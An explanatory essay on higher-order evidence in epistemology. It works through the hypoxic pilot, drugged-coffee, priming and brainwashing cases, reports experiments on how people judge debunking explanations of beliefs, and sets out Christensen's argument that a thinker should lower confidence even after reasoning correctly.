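# Higher-order evidence: should you lower your confidence on learning that your belief may have been formed unreliably?

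## What is higher-order evidence, and what is the dispute about?

Higher-order evidence is evidence about how well someone has judged, or is able to judge, the evidence they have. In an example from Christensen's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), a medical resident diagnoses a patient, prescribes treatment, and then hears from a nurse that the resident has been awake for 36 hours. The resident's lack of sleep is not evidence about what is wrong with the patient, but most people would still want the resident to be less sure of the diagnosis until someone has rechecked it. Philosophers disagree about whether that reaction is right when the original diagnosis was sound, and about why.

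Their standard example is a pilot. Schoenfield (2018), in *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence*, describes Aisha, who wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She reads her dials, gauges and maps. She knows that this evidence makes it either 99% likely that she has enough fuel or 99% likely that she doesn't, but finding out which takes a complicated calculation. She does the calculation and concludes that she has enough, which is what the evidence supports. Then she notices that her altitude puts her at serious risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning. She knows that pilots who do this kind of calculation at this height get the correct answer only half the time. How confident should she now be that she has enough fuel?

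Hypoxia suits the example because the sufferer often cannot feel it. Elga (2008), *Lucky to be rational*, a conference talk with an early version of the case, quotes a flying magazine's warning that a hypoxic pilot may feel more relaxed and confident than usual. The 50% figure does not appear in that talk and is a stipulation, not a medical finding. When Stephens, Kennedy and colleagues exposed pilots to a simulated altitude of 15,000 feet, they found no cognitive deficit on written, computer-based or simulated flight tasks, although the pilots reported working harder to keep up their performance. Philosophers use 50% because it is a round number that makes the pilot's judgment worthless as a guide. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, a later paper with its own variant of the case, suggests imagining that the flip of a fair coin inside the pilot's head decides which way she takes the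 evidence to point.

### The basic terms

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Someone with a credence of 0.5 that there is enough fuel thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false. Before Aisha looks at her altitude, her credence that there is enough fuel should be 0.99.

Evidential support is a relation between a body of evidence and a claim. Ye's *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* describes this relation as logical, statistical or explanatory, meaning that the evidence may entail the claim, make it probable, or be best explained by its truth. On this view, the gauge readings support the claim about the fuel to degree 0.99 whether or not any pilot works that out.

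First-order evidence, such as Aisha's readings, bears directly on the question at issue. Her altitude is higher-order evidence because it bears on her handling of the readings. Christensen illustrates the contrast with weather predictions. An updated forecast may oblige you to lower your credence in sun tomorrow. So may the discovery that your predictions are systematically too optimistic, though that discovery is about you rather than the weather. He connects the difference to two ways people are fallible: they can have too little evidence, and they can draw the wrong conclusion from the evidence they have.

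Higher-order evidence is harder to define strictly than the examples suggest. In *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, Chen and Worsnip consider defining it as any evidence about whether a belief is rational or whether your evidence supports it. That definition covers nearly all evidence. For example, a poll that puts the Democrats well ahead is ordinary evidence that they will win, but it should also make you more confident that your evidence supports a Democratic win, so it counts as higher-order evidence too. Requiring that higher-order evidence not be evidence about the first-order claim at all would exclude a case that many epistemologists want to keep, in which Sherlock Holmes tells you that the clues you have both examined point to the priest. Claims with strong evidence are usually true, so Holmes's remark is also some evidence that the priest did it.

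Chen and Worsnip define evidence as higher-order with respect to a claim if it bears on whether believing the claim is rational, and any effect it has on your belief in the claim comes from that. Aisha's altitude fits because it would affect her opinion about the fuel only through what it indicates about her reasoning. On this definition, the same evidence can be higher-order on one question and first-order on another. Her altitude, for example, is first-order evidence on whether she is at risk of hypoxia.

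A defeater is new information that takes away some or all of a belief's justification. DiPaolo's *Higher-Order Defeat Is Object-Independent* (2016) gives a simple example. Bob has seen many swans, all white, and believes that every swan is white. Then he learns of a black one, which defeats his belief by showing that it is false. Aisha's altitude, by contrast, does not show that the tank is short of fuel. Philosophers who think it takes away her justification anyway call this higher-order defeat, but they disagree about what kind of defeater it is.

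### Irrational or unreliable?

When you learn that something has gone wrong with your thinking, you may be learning that your belief was irrational, meaning that it did not fit your evidence, or that you were unreliable, meaning that your way of forming the belief was unlikely to lead to the truth. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Dorst 2020) uses two cases to show that these faults can occur separately. In the first, you believe what you read in a textbook, with no way of knowing that it is full of fabrications, so your new beliefs are rational but unreliable. In the second, an apparent crackpot emails you a work predicting the future, and you believe all of it. The crackpot really can see the future, but all your evidence suggests otherwise, so your beliefs are reliable but irrational.

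Someone who finds out that the textbook was fake has learned that their belief was formed unreliably, though not irrationally. Ye adds a more ordinary example, in which a doctor learns that a drug has made her bad at noticing her patient's symptoms. Even if she reasons impeccably from the symptoms she does notice, her diagnosis will probably be wrong.

In Aisha's case the two notions overlap. The 50% figure concerns reliability, but hypoxic pilots do so badly because they reason badly, so the figure is also a reason to suspect that her conclusion doesn't fit her readings. Because of this overlap, many discussions can switch between the two notions without harm. The choice matters when someone asks how far Aisha's credence should move, because a rule that ties credence to the chance of being right may yield a different credence from one that ties it to what the evidence probably supports.

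Ye distinguishes evidence of irrationality and evidence of unreliability from evidence about whether a person's evidence supports their conclusion. If you learn that I reached my verdict by tossing a coin, you learn that my method was irrational and unreliable, but nothing about whether my evidence supports the verdict.

### Why the pilot has to be right

Aisha did the calculation correctly, so her altitude is misleading evidence that she made an error. Philosophers deliberately make the first-order reasoning sound in this case to isolate the question about higher-order evidence. If she had made an arithmetic mistake, the readings would not have supported her conclusion, and she would have had a reason to give it up that had nothing to do with oxygen.

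Elga holds that even if the altitude does not affect the pilot and she calculates flawlessly, it would still be unreasonable for her to stay confident in her calculations once she realizes the risk. The evidence misleads her, but that is no objection, because people often have to follow misleading evidence. A detective who finds a suspect's fingerprints on the weapon should suspect that person until she has some reason to think the prints were planted, even if they were. Christensen extends the point to a thinker with a perfect grasp of logic and of what evidence supports. She could still receive powerful evidence that someone had given her a drug that distorts reasoning, and he sees no way that her perfection would make it rational to disregard that evidence.

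The stipulation matters because Aisha cannot check it by introspection. Christensen's main example illustrates this. You volunteer for an experiment on a drug that ruins people's performance on simple logic puzzles. About 80% of people are susceptible, and they almost always get the answers wrong while feeling normal. The experimenters show you videos of them defending absurd answers with great conviction. You drink a coffee and try a practice question: all bulls are fierce, and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, so what follows? You answer very confidently that Ferdinand is not a bull. Then the experimenters tell you that the drug was in the coffee. Your answer is correct and follows logically from the premises, so no fact about the coffee could make it false. But the people in the videos also felt that they had seen the answer clearly. Going over the puzzle again would help little, since you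 would be using the same faculties that the drug may have impaired.

The readings support the claim that Aisha has enough fuel. Her altitude is no evidence that the tank is low, and it doesn't seem to weaken the connection between the readings and the fuel either. Ye illustrates this second point with a detective who believes, based on fingerprints and witnesses, that Jack is the murderer, and who then learns that a drug is making her judge homicide cases more or less at random. It would be odd for her to infer that Jack's guilt is not the best explanation of the fingerprints, though she should infer that if she learned that someone had planted them. So the readings and the altitude together still appear to support the claim about the fuel, and if people should believe what their total evidence supports, Aisha should remain 0.99 confident. But then she would be thinking "I have enough fuel,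 and I came to think so by a process no better than a coin toss", which sounds incoherent.

Dorst describes a related puzzle. A sleep-deprived student correctly answers 427 to a math problem, but a teaching assistant mistakenly tells her that she is way off. The parameters of the problem still entail 427, while the assistant's remark gives her reason to think that her evidence did not support that answer. If she took both at face value, she would believe that the answer is 427 and that her evidence doesn't support this. This state is called epistemic akrasia, which means holding a belief while thinking it is irrational or unsupported by your evidence. The term comes from the older notion of akrasia, or weakness of will, which means acting against your own judgment about what you should do.

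The step in the puzzle most open to challenge is the claim that the total evidence still supports what the readings supported alone. Philosophers who think Aisha should lower her credence can deny it. As Schoenfield sets out their position, the readings alone support a credence of 0.99, but the readings together with the altitude support 0.5. That removes the conflict, but they still have to explain how the altitude changes what the evidence supports.

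### Three answers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* sorts the replies into three, each with a debt attached.

- **The defeat view:** Aisha must become less confident that she has enough fuel, even though she assessed her readings correctly. Its defenders have to explain how a fact about her brain can bear on what she should think about her tank, and how this kind of defeat fits into a wider theory of rational belief.
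- **The steadfast view:** Aisha should keep her high confidence about the fuel and go on thinking that her readings support it. Its defenders have to explain why this is not plain dogmatism in someone who knows how pilots fare at her altitude.
- **The level-splitting view:** Aisha should keep her high confidence about the fuel while doubting that her readings support it. Its defenders have to explain how epistemic akrasia can be rational.

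Authors use different labels for these views. Schoenfield calls the defeat view "calibrationism" and uses "steadfastness" for any view on which Aisha's credence about the fuel stays at 0.99, whatever she comes to think about her own reasoning. Schoenfield therefore classes Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, a leading critic of higher-order defeat, as a steadfaster, while in the encyclopedia she is listed as a level-splitter.

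### Where the question came from

The worry is much older than the terminology. Whiting's *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence* traces it to ancient and modern skepticism and quotes Descartes, who rejected every proof he had previously accepted because people make mistakes in even the simplest geometry and he judged himself as liable to err as anyone. Few people in the current debate want to go that far. But defenders of the defeat view have to explain where the doubt stops, since evidence of bias, fatigue and wishful thinking is easy to find.

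The modern debate grew out of work on peer disagreement, which asks what you should think when someone with the same evidence and ability reaches a different conclusion. In 2005, Thomas Kelly introduced the term "higher-order evidence" in that context, and Richard Feldman called it "second-order evidence". Both meant evidence about what other evidence supports. The literature has since used "higher-order evidence" for this and for evidence about the thinker's own competence, which is slightly different. Feldman (2009) argued that the puzzles about disagreement are mainly puzzles about the impact of higher-order evidence.

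Disagreement makes it hard to isolate the effect of doubts about one's own thinking. In Christensen's restaurant case, you and a friend with an equally good record at mental arithmetic divide the same bill; you get $43 each and she gets $45. Her answer suggests that you may have made a mistake, but it is also direct evidence about the bill, as a second calculator's display would be. Chen and Worsnip argue that disagreement regularly plays both roles at once. Learning that your coffee was drugged or that the air in your cockpit is thin gives you no evidence about the answer itself. These single-person cases are cleaner, and much of the later literature has moved to them.

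The range of cases has grown to include religious upbringing, political wishful thinking and, in De Benedetto and Peruzzi's *Higher-order evidence and legal cross-examination* (2026), the courtroom. Few of these cases include a specific error rate like the pilot's 50%. A person who realizes that she would hold different religious beliefs had she grown up in another community learns something about where her beliefs came from, but not how often beliefs formed that way are wrong.

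## What do you learn when you learn that you were brainwashed or primed?

Someone who learns that she was manipulated usually knows less than Aisha, who knows how often pilots at her altitude make mistakes. A person who learns that she was brainwashed may not know how it changed her thinking, or whether it affected the belief in question.

### A priming experiment

Priming means exposing people to a cue, often one they don't consciously notice, that influences what they think or do next. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, describes an experiment in which you watch a short video and then read some data on whether pet therapy helps chronically ill elderly patients. You know nothing about the subject, but the data seem so overwhelming that you buy a dog for your grandmother, who hates animals. The experimenters then email you to say that, for half the subjects, the video contained subliminal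 cues that pushed them towards a particular interpretation of the data. All the primed subjects came to believe what the cues suggested and thought the data gave compelling grounds for it. The experimenters can't tell you which group you were in.

To make the case parallel to Aisha's, suppose that you were in the unprimed group, that the data do show that pet therapy works, and that you read them correctly. Vavova grants that you may have been this lucky but thinks you should still worry. You can't dismiss the email by reasoning that pet therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you must therefore have escaped the priming. The experimenter, who has studied the same data, can dismiss the thought that priming would have changed her mind. She too might have been primed by someone, but she has no evidence that she was, whereas you have evidence that your chance of having been primed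 is about 50%.

*Rational Humility and Other Epistemic Killjoys* (Vavova 2010) gives an earlier version of the case, about global warming. In that version, the letter also says that the unprimed subjects found the same data equally compelling evidence for the opposite conclusion. Since the two groups are the same size and contradict each other, half the subjects are wrong, which gives you an error rate like Aisha's. The pet-therapy email doesn't say what the unprimed subjects concluded. A 50% chance of having been primed is therefore not a 50% chance of being wrong, because the cues may have pushed people towards the truth.

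### A brainwashing case

Vavova mentions brainwashing by a dictator only in passing. *Indoctrination Anxiety and the Etiology of Belief* (DiPaolo and Simpson 2016) gives a fuller case, though of indoctrination. Ernest, a minister in 1880s New York, preaches that women's suffrage subverts God's plan. A radical aunt once showed him a feminist book, and he had some sympathy for it, but his seminary teachers chastised him for this, and his community's approval later strengthened his opposition. His aunt tells him that he opposes suffrage only because he was raised to think patriarchy natural. DiPaolo and Simpson consider indoctrination worse than an accident of upbringing, because it is a method geared towards making people believe things they would otherwise reject.

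Ernest's case doesn't isolate the effect of the news, since he seems to have given up his earlier view under pressure rather than because of the evidence. In the following illustration, which doesn't come from a published source, the evidence is good and the person weighs it well.

Irena went to a boarding school run by a political movement. Twenty years later she spends a month in a public archive, trying to find out whether a former government caused a famine by exporting grain. She reads shipping records, harvest reports and ministers' letters and concludes that it did. The documents strongly support that conclusion, and she has read them correctly. Then a former teacher sends her the school's training manual. The staff kept pupils short of sleep, cut them off from their families and shamed doubters in public, so that the pupils would blame the government for the famine and find any document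 about it incriminating. The staff later tested the method by giving some former pupils a forged archive that cleared the government, and nine out of ten still thought it incriminated the government.

Irena remembers how convincing the documents were. But the former pupils who read the forged archive would remember the same thing.

### What the influence may have done

"You were brainwashed" can describe several different things, and only some of them are compatible with Irena having assessed her evidence correctly.

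The school may have put the belief in her head without her weighing any evidence. Vavova's example is someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe Portland is the capital of Maine. Such a belief might happen to fit her evidence, but she never assessed that evidence, so the case falls outside the stipulation.

The school may instead have biased how she weighed the evidence. The priming in Vavova's experiment works this way, and Elga describes a milder form in which graduate students accept their professors' arguments despite flaws they should have caught by their own standards. A biased person can still satisfy the stipulation if the bias made no difference on this occasion, either because she resisted it or because it pushed her toward the conclusion the evidence supported.

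The school could also have controlled what Irena read. Suppose the movement had removed every document favourable to the government from the archive. She could then weigh each remaining page perfectly and still be misled. This case fits the stipulation, but learning of it would mainly give her reason to doubt her documents, not her judgment. A historian who never attended the school but reached the same conclusion from the same papers would also have to reconsider if he heard that someone had purged the archive. Hearing about the training manual would give him no reason to reconsider, because the manual casts doubt only on the school's pupils.

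Finally, the school may have changed her standards for what counts as good reasoning. She may then have applied the new standards faultlessly, in which case whether she assessed the evidence correctly depends on whether those standards are good.

A single manipulation can do more than one of these things, and the person who learns of it often can't tell which. Irena's manual is evidence mainly of biased weighing, because the former pupils looked at the forged documents and misread them. If she had learned only that the school "brainwashed" its pupils, she would not know whether to distrust her reading of the documents or look for missing ones.

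### Is the belief still based on the evidence?

Irena's school pushed her towards a conclusion that her documents also support, so it is hard to say why she believes it. At least four causal explanations fit what she knows.

In one version, the conditioning did nothing. It would have taken effect only if she had started to doubt, but she read the documents and saw what they showed. So her belief is based on the evidence in the ordinary way, and the manual is misleading, just as the altitude is misleading for a pilot it doesn't affect.

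In another case, the documents and the conditioning both influenced Irena, and either alone would have produced her belief. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and the stock example is a victim hit by two bullets at once, either of which would have been fatal. Irena would have blamed the government whatever the documents contained, but that doesn't prove that they played no part in her belief. By the same reasoning, the conditioning would have played no part either, since the documents alone would have convinced her, and her belief, like the victim's death, would have no cause.

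The conditioning may instead have worked by making the documents look convincing. She would then sincerely cite them as her reason, as Vavova's primed subjects cite the data. But she would have found them convincing whatever they contained, so her belief did not depend on what they show. This does not seem to be basing a belief on evidence in any sense that does her credit, and the case does not satisfy the stipulation.

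The last possibility is that the conditioning only added to her confidence. In *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*, a reply to Elga, Schechter asks about beliefs that an irrelevant factor caused "in part". If the documents support a credence of 0.8 and the conditioning raised hers to 0.95, she was overconfident before she saw the manual, and should lower her credence to 0.8 for that reason alone.

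Whiting distinguishes between whether it is rational for a person to believe something, given her evidence and whether or not she believes it, and whether she holds the belief rationally. If the conditioning made the documents look convincing regardless of their contents, it was rational for Irena to blame the government, but she didn't hold that belief rationally. Whiting notes that some philosophers think higher-order evidence affects only whether a belief is rationally held. On that view, the manual would undermine the rationality of Irena's belief without weakening the case against the government.

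Being manipulated and learning about it can therefore undermine Irena's belief in separate ways. If the school spoiled the basis of her belief, it did so whether or not she ever finds out. Finding out may give her a reason for doubt even if the basis is intact, and the dispute over higher-order evidence is about that reason. Like Aisha, Irena can't tell by introspection whether her original basis was sound.

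Overdetermination also supports Vavova's later diagnosis of the worry, which is that the beliefs you actually have may not be reliably formed, and not simply that you would have believed something else. In her earlier work, she considers a condition called background dependence: you believe a claim, but if some part of your background had been different, you wouldn't have believed it, even with the same relevant evidence. She points out that this covers too much, since it applies to the experimenter as well as the subject. It also covers too little, because if Irena's belief has two sufficient causes, she would have blamed the government even without the school, yet the manual is still disturbing.

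### How strong is the news?

How much doubt you should have on learning that you may have been brainwashed or primed depends on how likely it is that the influence reached you and how badly it distorts judgment. Vavova observes that a 70% chance of being in the primed group should worry you much more than a 30% chance. She also contrasts two conversations. In one, a friend remarks that you might both be brains in vats, fed experiences by a machine, which only reminds you of a possibility that was always there. In the other, the friend confesses to having tossed a coin yesterday to decide whether to put your brain in a vat, which makes it 50% likely that you are in one.

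A variant in the 2010 version illustrates the second point. In it, priming improves reasoning by blocking a common fallacy, so the subject who may have been primed now has less reason to worry, and the experimenter who knows that she wasn't primed has more. A report of priming is a reason to worry only if priming makes people worse at judging the question.

It is doubtful that real priming does much. In the best-known experiment, according to The Psychologist, students who had been thinking about words related to old age took about one second longer to walk roughly 10 metres to an elevator. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told readers that the evidence for such effects was strong. Doyen and colleagues then tested whether the experimenters' expectations could be responsible, by leading some experimenters to expect primed participants to walk more slowly and others to expect them to walk faster.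 According to Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), the slowing appeared only when the experimenters expected it, and manual stopwatch timings followed their expectations even more closely than objective measurements did.

Business Insider's *One of the most controversial ideas in psychology* reports that most studies of this type failed when other researchers repeated them, though it describes a newer paper that found a weak effect over short time spans. Sherman and Rivers (2021) think the term "social priming" is meaningless as people use it. If they are right, findings about one kind of priming may not apply to another. Even if a cue could slow someone's walk by a second, that effect would be far weaker than one that makes every subject misread a set of data.

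Someone who received Vavova's email in real life could therefore reasonably wonder whether the video had any effect. In the story, the experimenters found that every primed subject held the belief they were primed to hold, which settles the question. The effect is stipulated, as the 50% is in Aisha's case, but we can still use the case to ask what a person should think if the effect were real.

Whether brainwashing works is also disputed. Massimo Introvigne, a scholar of new religious movements, writes that most academics and courts have long rejected brainwashing theories, although some sociologists still defend them. If no technique reliably implants beliefs, being told that you were brainwashed should worry you less than the word suggests. Irena's main reason to doubt her belief is the test with the forged archive. Without it, she would know that the school treated her cruelly and wanted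 her to blame the government, but not that its methods worked.

Learning about a real influence may not remove it. Greenspan and Loftus (2021) give some reason to doubt that telling participants about a deception after an experiment fully undoes its effects. They cite research showing that inadmissible evidence affects jurors' verdicts even when the jurors have been told to disregard it. So Irena can't assume that she can now look at the documents afresh, and rereading them may help her as little as going over the puzzle again helps Christensen's drugged volunteer. Vavova allows that asking an expert might restore a person's confidence, but this doesn't settle what the person should believe in the meantime.

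If the news is weak or vague, you may have reason to check your belief but not to change it. Yarandi's *On the practical significance of irrelevant factors* describes "gray cases", in which learning where a belief came from causes worry but doesn't justify giving the belief up. Yarandi argues that the person then has a reason to act to settle the worry. If Irena had only a rumour about the school, she might ask an outside historian to read the papers while continuing to believe what they seem to show.

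### How people respond to explanations of their beliefs

An explanation "debunks" a belief when it undermines the belief by describing how the belief arose, without offering evidence that the belief is false. In *When and why people think beliefs are “debunked” by scientific explanations*, Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo report five online experiments in the United States on whether people think scientific explanations debunk beliefs in this sense.

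In the first experiment, participants read about Michael, who holds a belief about science, religion or morality, such as that God exists. A brain scan shows activity in a particular region when he expresses the belief. Some participants read that this activity usually accompanies true beliefs, some that it usually accompanies false ones, and some only that it accompanies beliefs on that subject. They rated how the information should change Michael's confidence, from −3 (a large shift against the belief) to +3 (a large shift in its favour). The next three experiments used similar questions but varied whether the process that produced the belief was working normally.

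| Experiment | Participants | What Michael learned | Mean advised change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | Activity linked to true beliefs | +1.36 |
| 1 | 173 | Activity linked to beliefs on that subject | +0.83 |
| 1 | 173 | Activity linked to false beliefs | −0.40 |
| 2 | 107 | Brain region working normally | +0.75 |
| 2 | 107 | Brain region working abnormally | −0.06 (no clear change) |
| 3 | 258 | Belief linked to a normal process | +0.34 |
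| 3 | 258 | Belief linked to an abnormal process | −0.17 (no clear change) |
| 4 | 196 | Brain system doing what it evolved to do | +0.39 |
| 4 | 196 | Brain system defective | −0.45 |

When participants read a neutral scientific explanation of Michael's belief, they thought he should become more confident, so they did not see scientific explanations as threatening in themselves. They thought he should become less confident when they learned that the process usually produced false beliefs or was defective, but the average drop was small. In the first experiment, Michael has just read that beliefs like his are usually wrong, so one might expect a larger drop. But the scale measured only changes in confidence, so it doesn't show how confident participants thought he should end up. For moral beliefs, however, participants did not think Michael should lose confidence even when the process was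 unreliable.

The fourth experiment also varied whether the brain activity was common or rare. This made no difference, but whether the system was working as it evolved to work did. The third experiment extended the question to genetic, cognitive and developmental explanations, and participants also predicted their own reactions. They expected a normal explanation of their belief to strengthen it and an abnormal one not to. They also expected an abnormal explanation of the opposite view to strengthen their belief more than a normal one would.

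The fifth experiment asked 539 people about a supposed discovery that explained belief in God or atheism, including whether schools should teach it and whether it needed independent replication. Atheists were more sceptical of the discovery when it traced atheism to abnormal rather than normal brain activity. Theists showed no significant difference of this kind. People may therefore resist a debunking explanation of their beliefs by doubting the explanation, which is reasonable if the science is weak but can also be a way to avoid reconsidering those beliefs when the science is sound.

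The third and fourth experiments excluded about half of those who signed up, mostly for failing comprehension or attention checks, though the main results held when the researchers included everyone who had finished. None of the experiments measured whether anyone's confidence actually fell. The explanations also described processes only as associated with a belief, not as its cause, so they are weaker than what Irena learned about her school.

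These experiments show how people respond to such explanations, not how they ought to respond. Participants did say what Michael *should* believe, but their answers are evidence of common opinion, which can be wrong about rationality. For example, treating a brain system that does "what it evolved to do" as a guide to truth assumes that evolution favours accurate beliefs, which philosophers and biologists dispute. Plunkett and colleagues suggest that a theory of how people ought to reason should be able to explain why they reason as they do. A theory could do this by explaining the common reaction as a mistake.

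## Why think confidence must fall even when the evidence was assessed correctly?

The best-known argument that confidence must fall comes from Christensen's 2010 paper and uses his drugged-coffee thought experiment. You correctly answer that Ferdinand is not a bull, then learn that your coffee was drugged. Suppose you are one of the 20% of people who are immune to the drug, and your reasoning was flawless. Christensen thinks you should still become much less confident of your answer.

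Not everyone shares that reaction. Christensen reports that some people find it obvious that you should be no more than 20% confident, others feel just as strongly that you should remain fully confident, and others favor something in between. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* lists Elga and Vavova among the philosophers who think confidence should fall, and Thomas Kelly, Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and Brian Weatherson among those who disagree. Christensen therefore needs reasons that could persuade someone who doesn't already agree with him.

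### Bets, prescriptions and the people in the videos

He first asks whether it would be reasonable to bet heavily on your answer. Suppose someone offers you a bet that pays you $10 if it is right and costs you $90 if it is wrong. If you are still 99% confident, you should expect to gain $9 on average (0.99 × $10 − 0.01 × $90), and you should take the bet if money is all you care about. If you are 20% confident, you should expect to lose $70. Most people who have just heard about the coffee would refuse the bet.

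Christensen then changes the example so that your conclusion is about the dose of a medicine for a critically ill patient. He thinks it would be morally wrong to write the prescription without asking someone else to confirm the dose, because the news about the drug should lower your confidence in your conclusion.

Christensen also imagines videos of earlier subjects, many of whom hotly insist that they must be immune because they can just see that their absurd answers are correct. You would be right to say that you were immune, but you would sound exactly like them.

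*Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?* (Christensen 2007) uses an earlier version of the case to consider whether being right makes a difference. You prove a theorem of logic after having coffee with your friend Jocko, and your palms are sweaty with excitement. A trusted colleague then tells you that Jocko has been slipping people a drug that causes reasoning errors in 99% of them, and that most of them notice no symptom except sweaty palms. An objector could say that a person immune to the drug has a proof, whereas the others only seem to themselves to have one, so what is irrational for them may be rational for the immune person. Christensen grants that the two are in different positions, since the affected person had already reasoned badly before hearing about the drug. But he denies that this allows the immune person to disregard the news, especially as those affected notice nothing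 wrong with their reasoning.

That last point won't persuade someone who thinks that what you should believe depends on the proof itself and not on how it feels.

### "My answer is right, so the drug didn't affect me"

If you could keep your full confidence in the answer, you could use it to argue that you are immune:

1. All bulls are fierce, and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull.
2. So Ferdinand is not a bull.
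3. That is the answer I gave, so I got the puzzle right.
4. People who are susceptible to the drug almost always get these puzzles wrong.
5. So I am almost certainly immune.

Suppose, for illustration, that susceptible people get one puzzle in a hundred right, and that you are still 99% confident of your answer. By this argument, one easy puzzle should raise your confidence that you are immune from 20% to about 95%. Susceptible people could reason the same way from their wrong answers. If a hundred subjects all did, each would be about 95% confident of being immune, and about 80 would be mistaken.

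Christensen thinks the argument begs the question, but he points out that it isn't circular in either of the familiar ways. A classically circular argument depends on a premise that is plausible only if you already accept the conclusion. Your premises are the puzzle, your answer and the agreed facts about the drug, and none of them presupposes that you are immune. A rule-circular argument uses a rule of inference that would be reliable only if the conclusion were true, as when someone argues that past patterns will continue because they always have. You reached your answer by rules of logic, which are reliable whether or not the drug affected you.

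Christensen's 2007 paper illustrates the fault with a driver who checks her fuel gauge against itself. She looks at the gauge once to find out how much fuel she has and again to find out what the gauge reads, sees that the two match, and concludes that the gauge is accurate. However often she does this, she will never detect an error. Looking up your answer in a logic book is a real check because the book's answer might differ from yours.

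The comparison is imperfect because the premises of the puzzle guarantee your answer, whereas a gauge reading doesn't guarantee that there is fuel in the tank. A defender of the steadfast view can therefore say that you have something better than a gauge reading. Christensen responds that the premises still guarantee your answer, but you are no longer in a position to trust your grasp of that guarantee.

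A friend who hasn't drunk the coffee could go through the same five steps about you, from the same premises, and reasonably conclude that you are immune. So the argument is bad only when the person whose reasoning is in doubt uses it. In a later lecture, *Rationality for the Self-Aware*, Christensen describes such a person as having to act as judge in her own case. His example is a pilot, Amelia, who reasons that her instruments indicate enough fuel, that she calculated the same result, and that hypoxia therefore hasn't spoiled her calculation. He rules out this inference with Independence, which requires her to assess her reliability without relying on the reasoning now in doubt.

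### Bracketing and its price

Christensen concludes that you must "bracket" your original reasons, meaning that you set them aside to at least some extent. If you could give the puzzle its full weight, you would be entitled to be extremely confident of your answer, and then to be confident that you are immune. He finds it absurd that you could be entitled to confidence in your immunity, so he infers that you may not give the puzzle its full weight. The argument supports some loss of confidence but doesn't determine how much, so people who think you may still rely partly on your own reasoning can accept it.

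The drawback of bracketing is that it leaves you unsure of an answer your premises entail, even though you have no reason to doubt those premises and saw correctly that the answer follows. No further evidence can undo that entailment.

In the later lecture, Christensen shows how this conflicts with the rules of probability. Before take-off, a reliable friend gives Amelia a note saying that Karla was born in May if and only if Kayla wasn't, and that either Kayla was born in May or the twins Layla and Lola both were. During the flight she works out that Karla was not born in May unless Layla was. This follows, because if Karla was born in May, Kayla wasn't, so the twins were. Then she notices her altitude. Her doubts about her logic give her no reason to distrust the note, so she might remain 95% confident of what it says while her confidence in the conclusion falls to 60%. But under the rules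 of probability, she must be at least as confident of a claim as of anything that entails it. Christensen thinks lowering her confidence is clearly the more rational option, but it leaves her beliefs flawed. He takes this to be a real conflict between requirements of rationality, which other philosophers dispute.

One could try to avoid this loss by saying that the rule "believe what your premises entail" was never quite right, and that the true rule makes an exception for people with reason to distrust their logic, so that someone who followed it would do nothing wrong. Christensen has no argument that such a rule is impossible, but he thinks it would hide the loss. He compares it with promising. If you have promised to talk to a friend's plants while she is away, you should sometimes break your promise to relieve someone's suffering. Having a master rule for exactly when to do so wouldn't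 show that promises have no value of their own.

*Dispossessing Defeat* offers another way to explain why lowering your confidence need not mean ignoring good evidence. On this account, your reasons are as strong as ever, but once you hear that you may have been drugged, you can no longer rely on them competently, so they are no longer available to you. When you become cautious, you respond properly to all the reasons you still have. The account has to explain, though, how hearing about the drug can take away an ability that the drug itself left intact.

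Bracketing is also needed outside logic. In another of Christensen's cases, you are a juror in a murder trial. You have evidence about Jocko's movements, habits, motives and car, and clear video footage that appears to show him bragging about the killing. His guilt is by far the best explanation, and you become extremely confident of it. Then you get strong evidence that someone slipped you a drug this morning that distorts people's judgment of explanations. Christensen thinks you should become much less confident, although the footage is as incriminating as before.

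He contrasts this with learning that Jocko had changed his appearance before the murder and has an identical twin who fits all the evidence. This should also lower your confidence, but you don't have to set anything aside. You can still ask what best explains your evidence and trust the result, which is that the evidence no longer points to Jocko in particular.

### Would a perfect reasoner have to do this?

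Bracketing might be only a precaution for people who make mistakes, one that a perfect reasoner could ignore. The philosopher Hartry Field proposed a definition of evidence that fits this idea. On his definition, evidence for or against a claim is whatever would affect the claim's credibility if we ignored thinkers' computational limits. Famous logicians' disbelief in a logical truth is not evidence against it in this sense, although Field agrees that ordinary people should lose confidence when experts disagree with them.

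Christensen replies that a perfect reasoner may not know that she is perfect, and in the 2007 paper he gives reasons to think she could never be certain of it. She reasons flawlessly from what she knows, but she still needs evidence about her own reliability. A spotless record can't rule out a first mistake. Feeling perfectly lucid can't rule one out either, because some impairments don't affect how thinking feels. So if she got strong evidence that she had taken the drug, she couldn't dismiss it by appealing to her perfection.

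In the same paper, Christensen considers the suggestion that she could be unsure of her general reliability and still be certain of each theorem she proves. Suppose she is only moderately confident of her ability to recognise theorems, and she becomes certain of 10,000 of them. If she keeps count, she can infer that she has been right 10,000 times in a row. That would take extraordinary ability or luck, and nobody has checked her work. This puts her in the same position as the driver with the fuel gauge. Christensen concludes that any doubt about her reasoning in general should make her slightly less than certain of each theorem.

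Christensen's "Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?" argues that if a thinker might have made a mistake about a theorem, something has already gone wrong with her beliefs. Either she is certain of the theorem and ignores the possibility of error, or she takes that possibility into account and gives a truth of logic less than full credence.

The argument shows that even a perfect reasoner can have evidence that she has made a mistake. To conclude that this evidence should make her less confident of her answer, we need a further premise, which Christensen calls Integration. Integration is the requirement that what you believe about the world must reflect what you believe about the reliability of the thinking behind it. Someone who holds the level-splitting view can accept everything Christensen says about the perfect reasoner's doubts but reject Integration.

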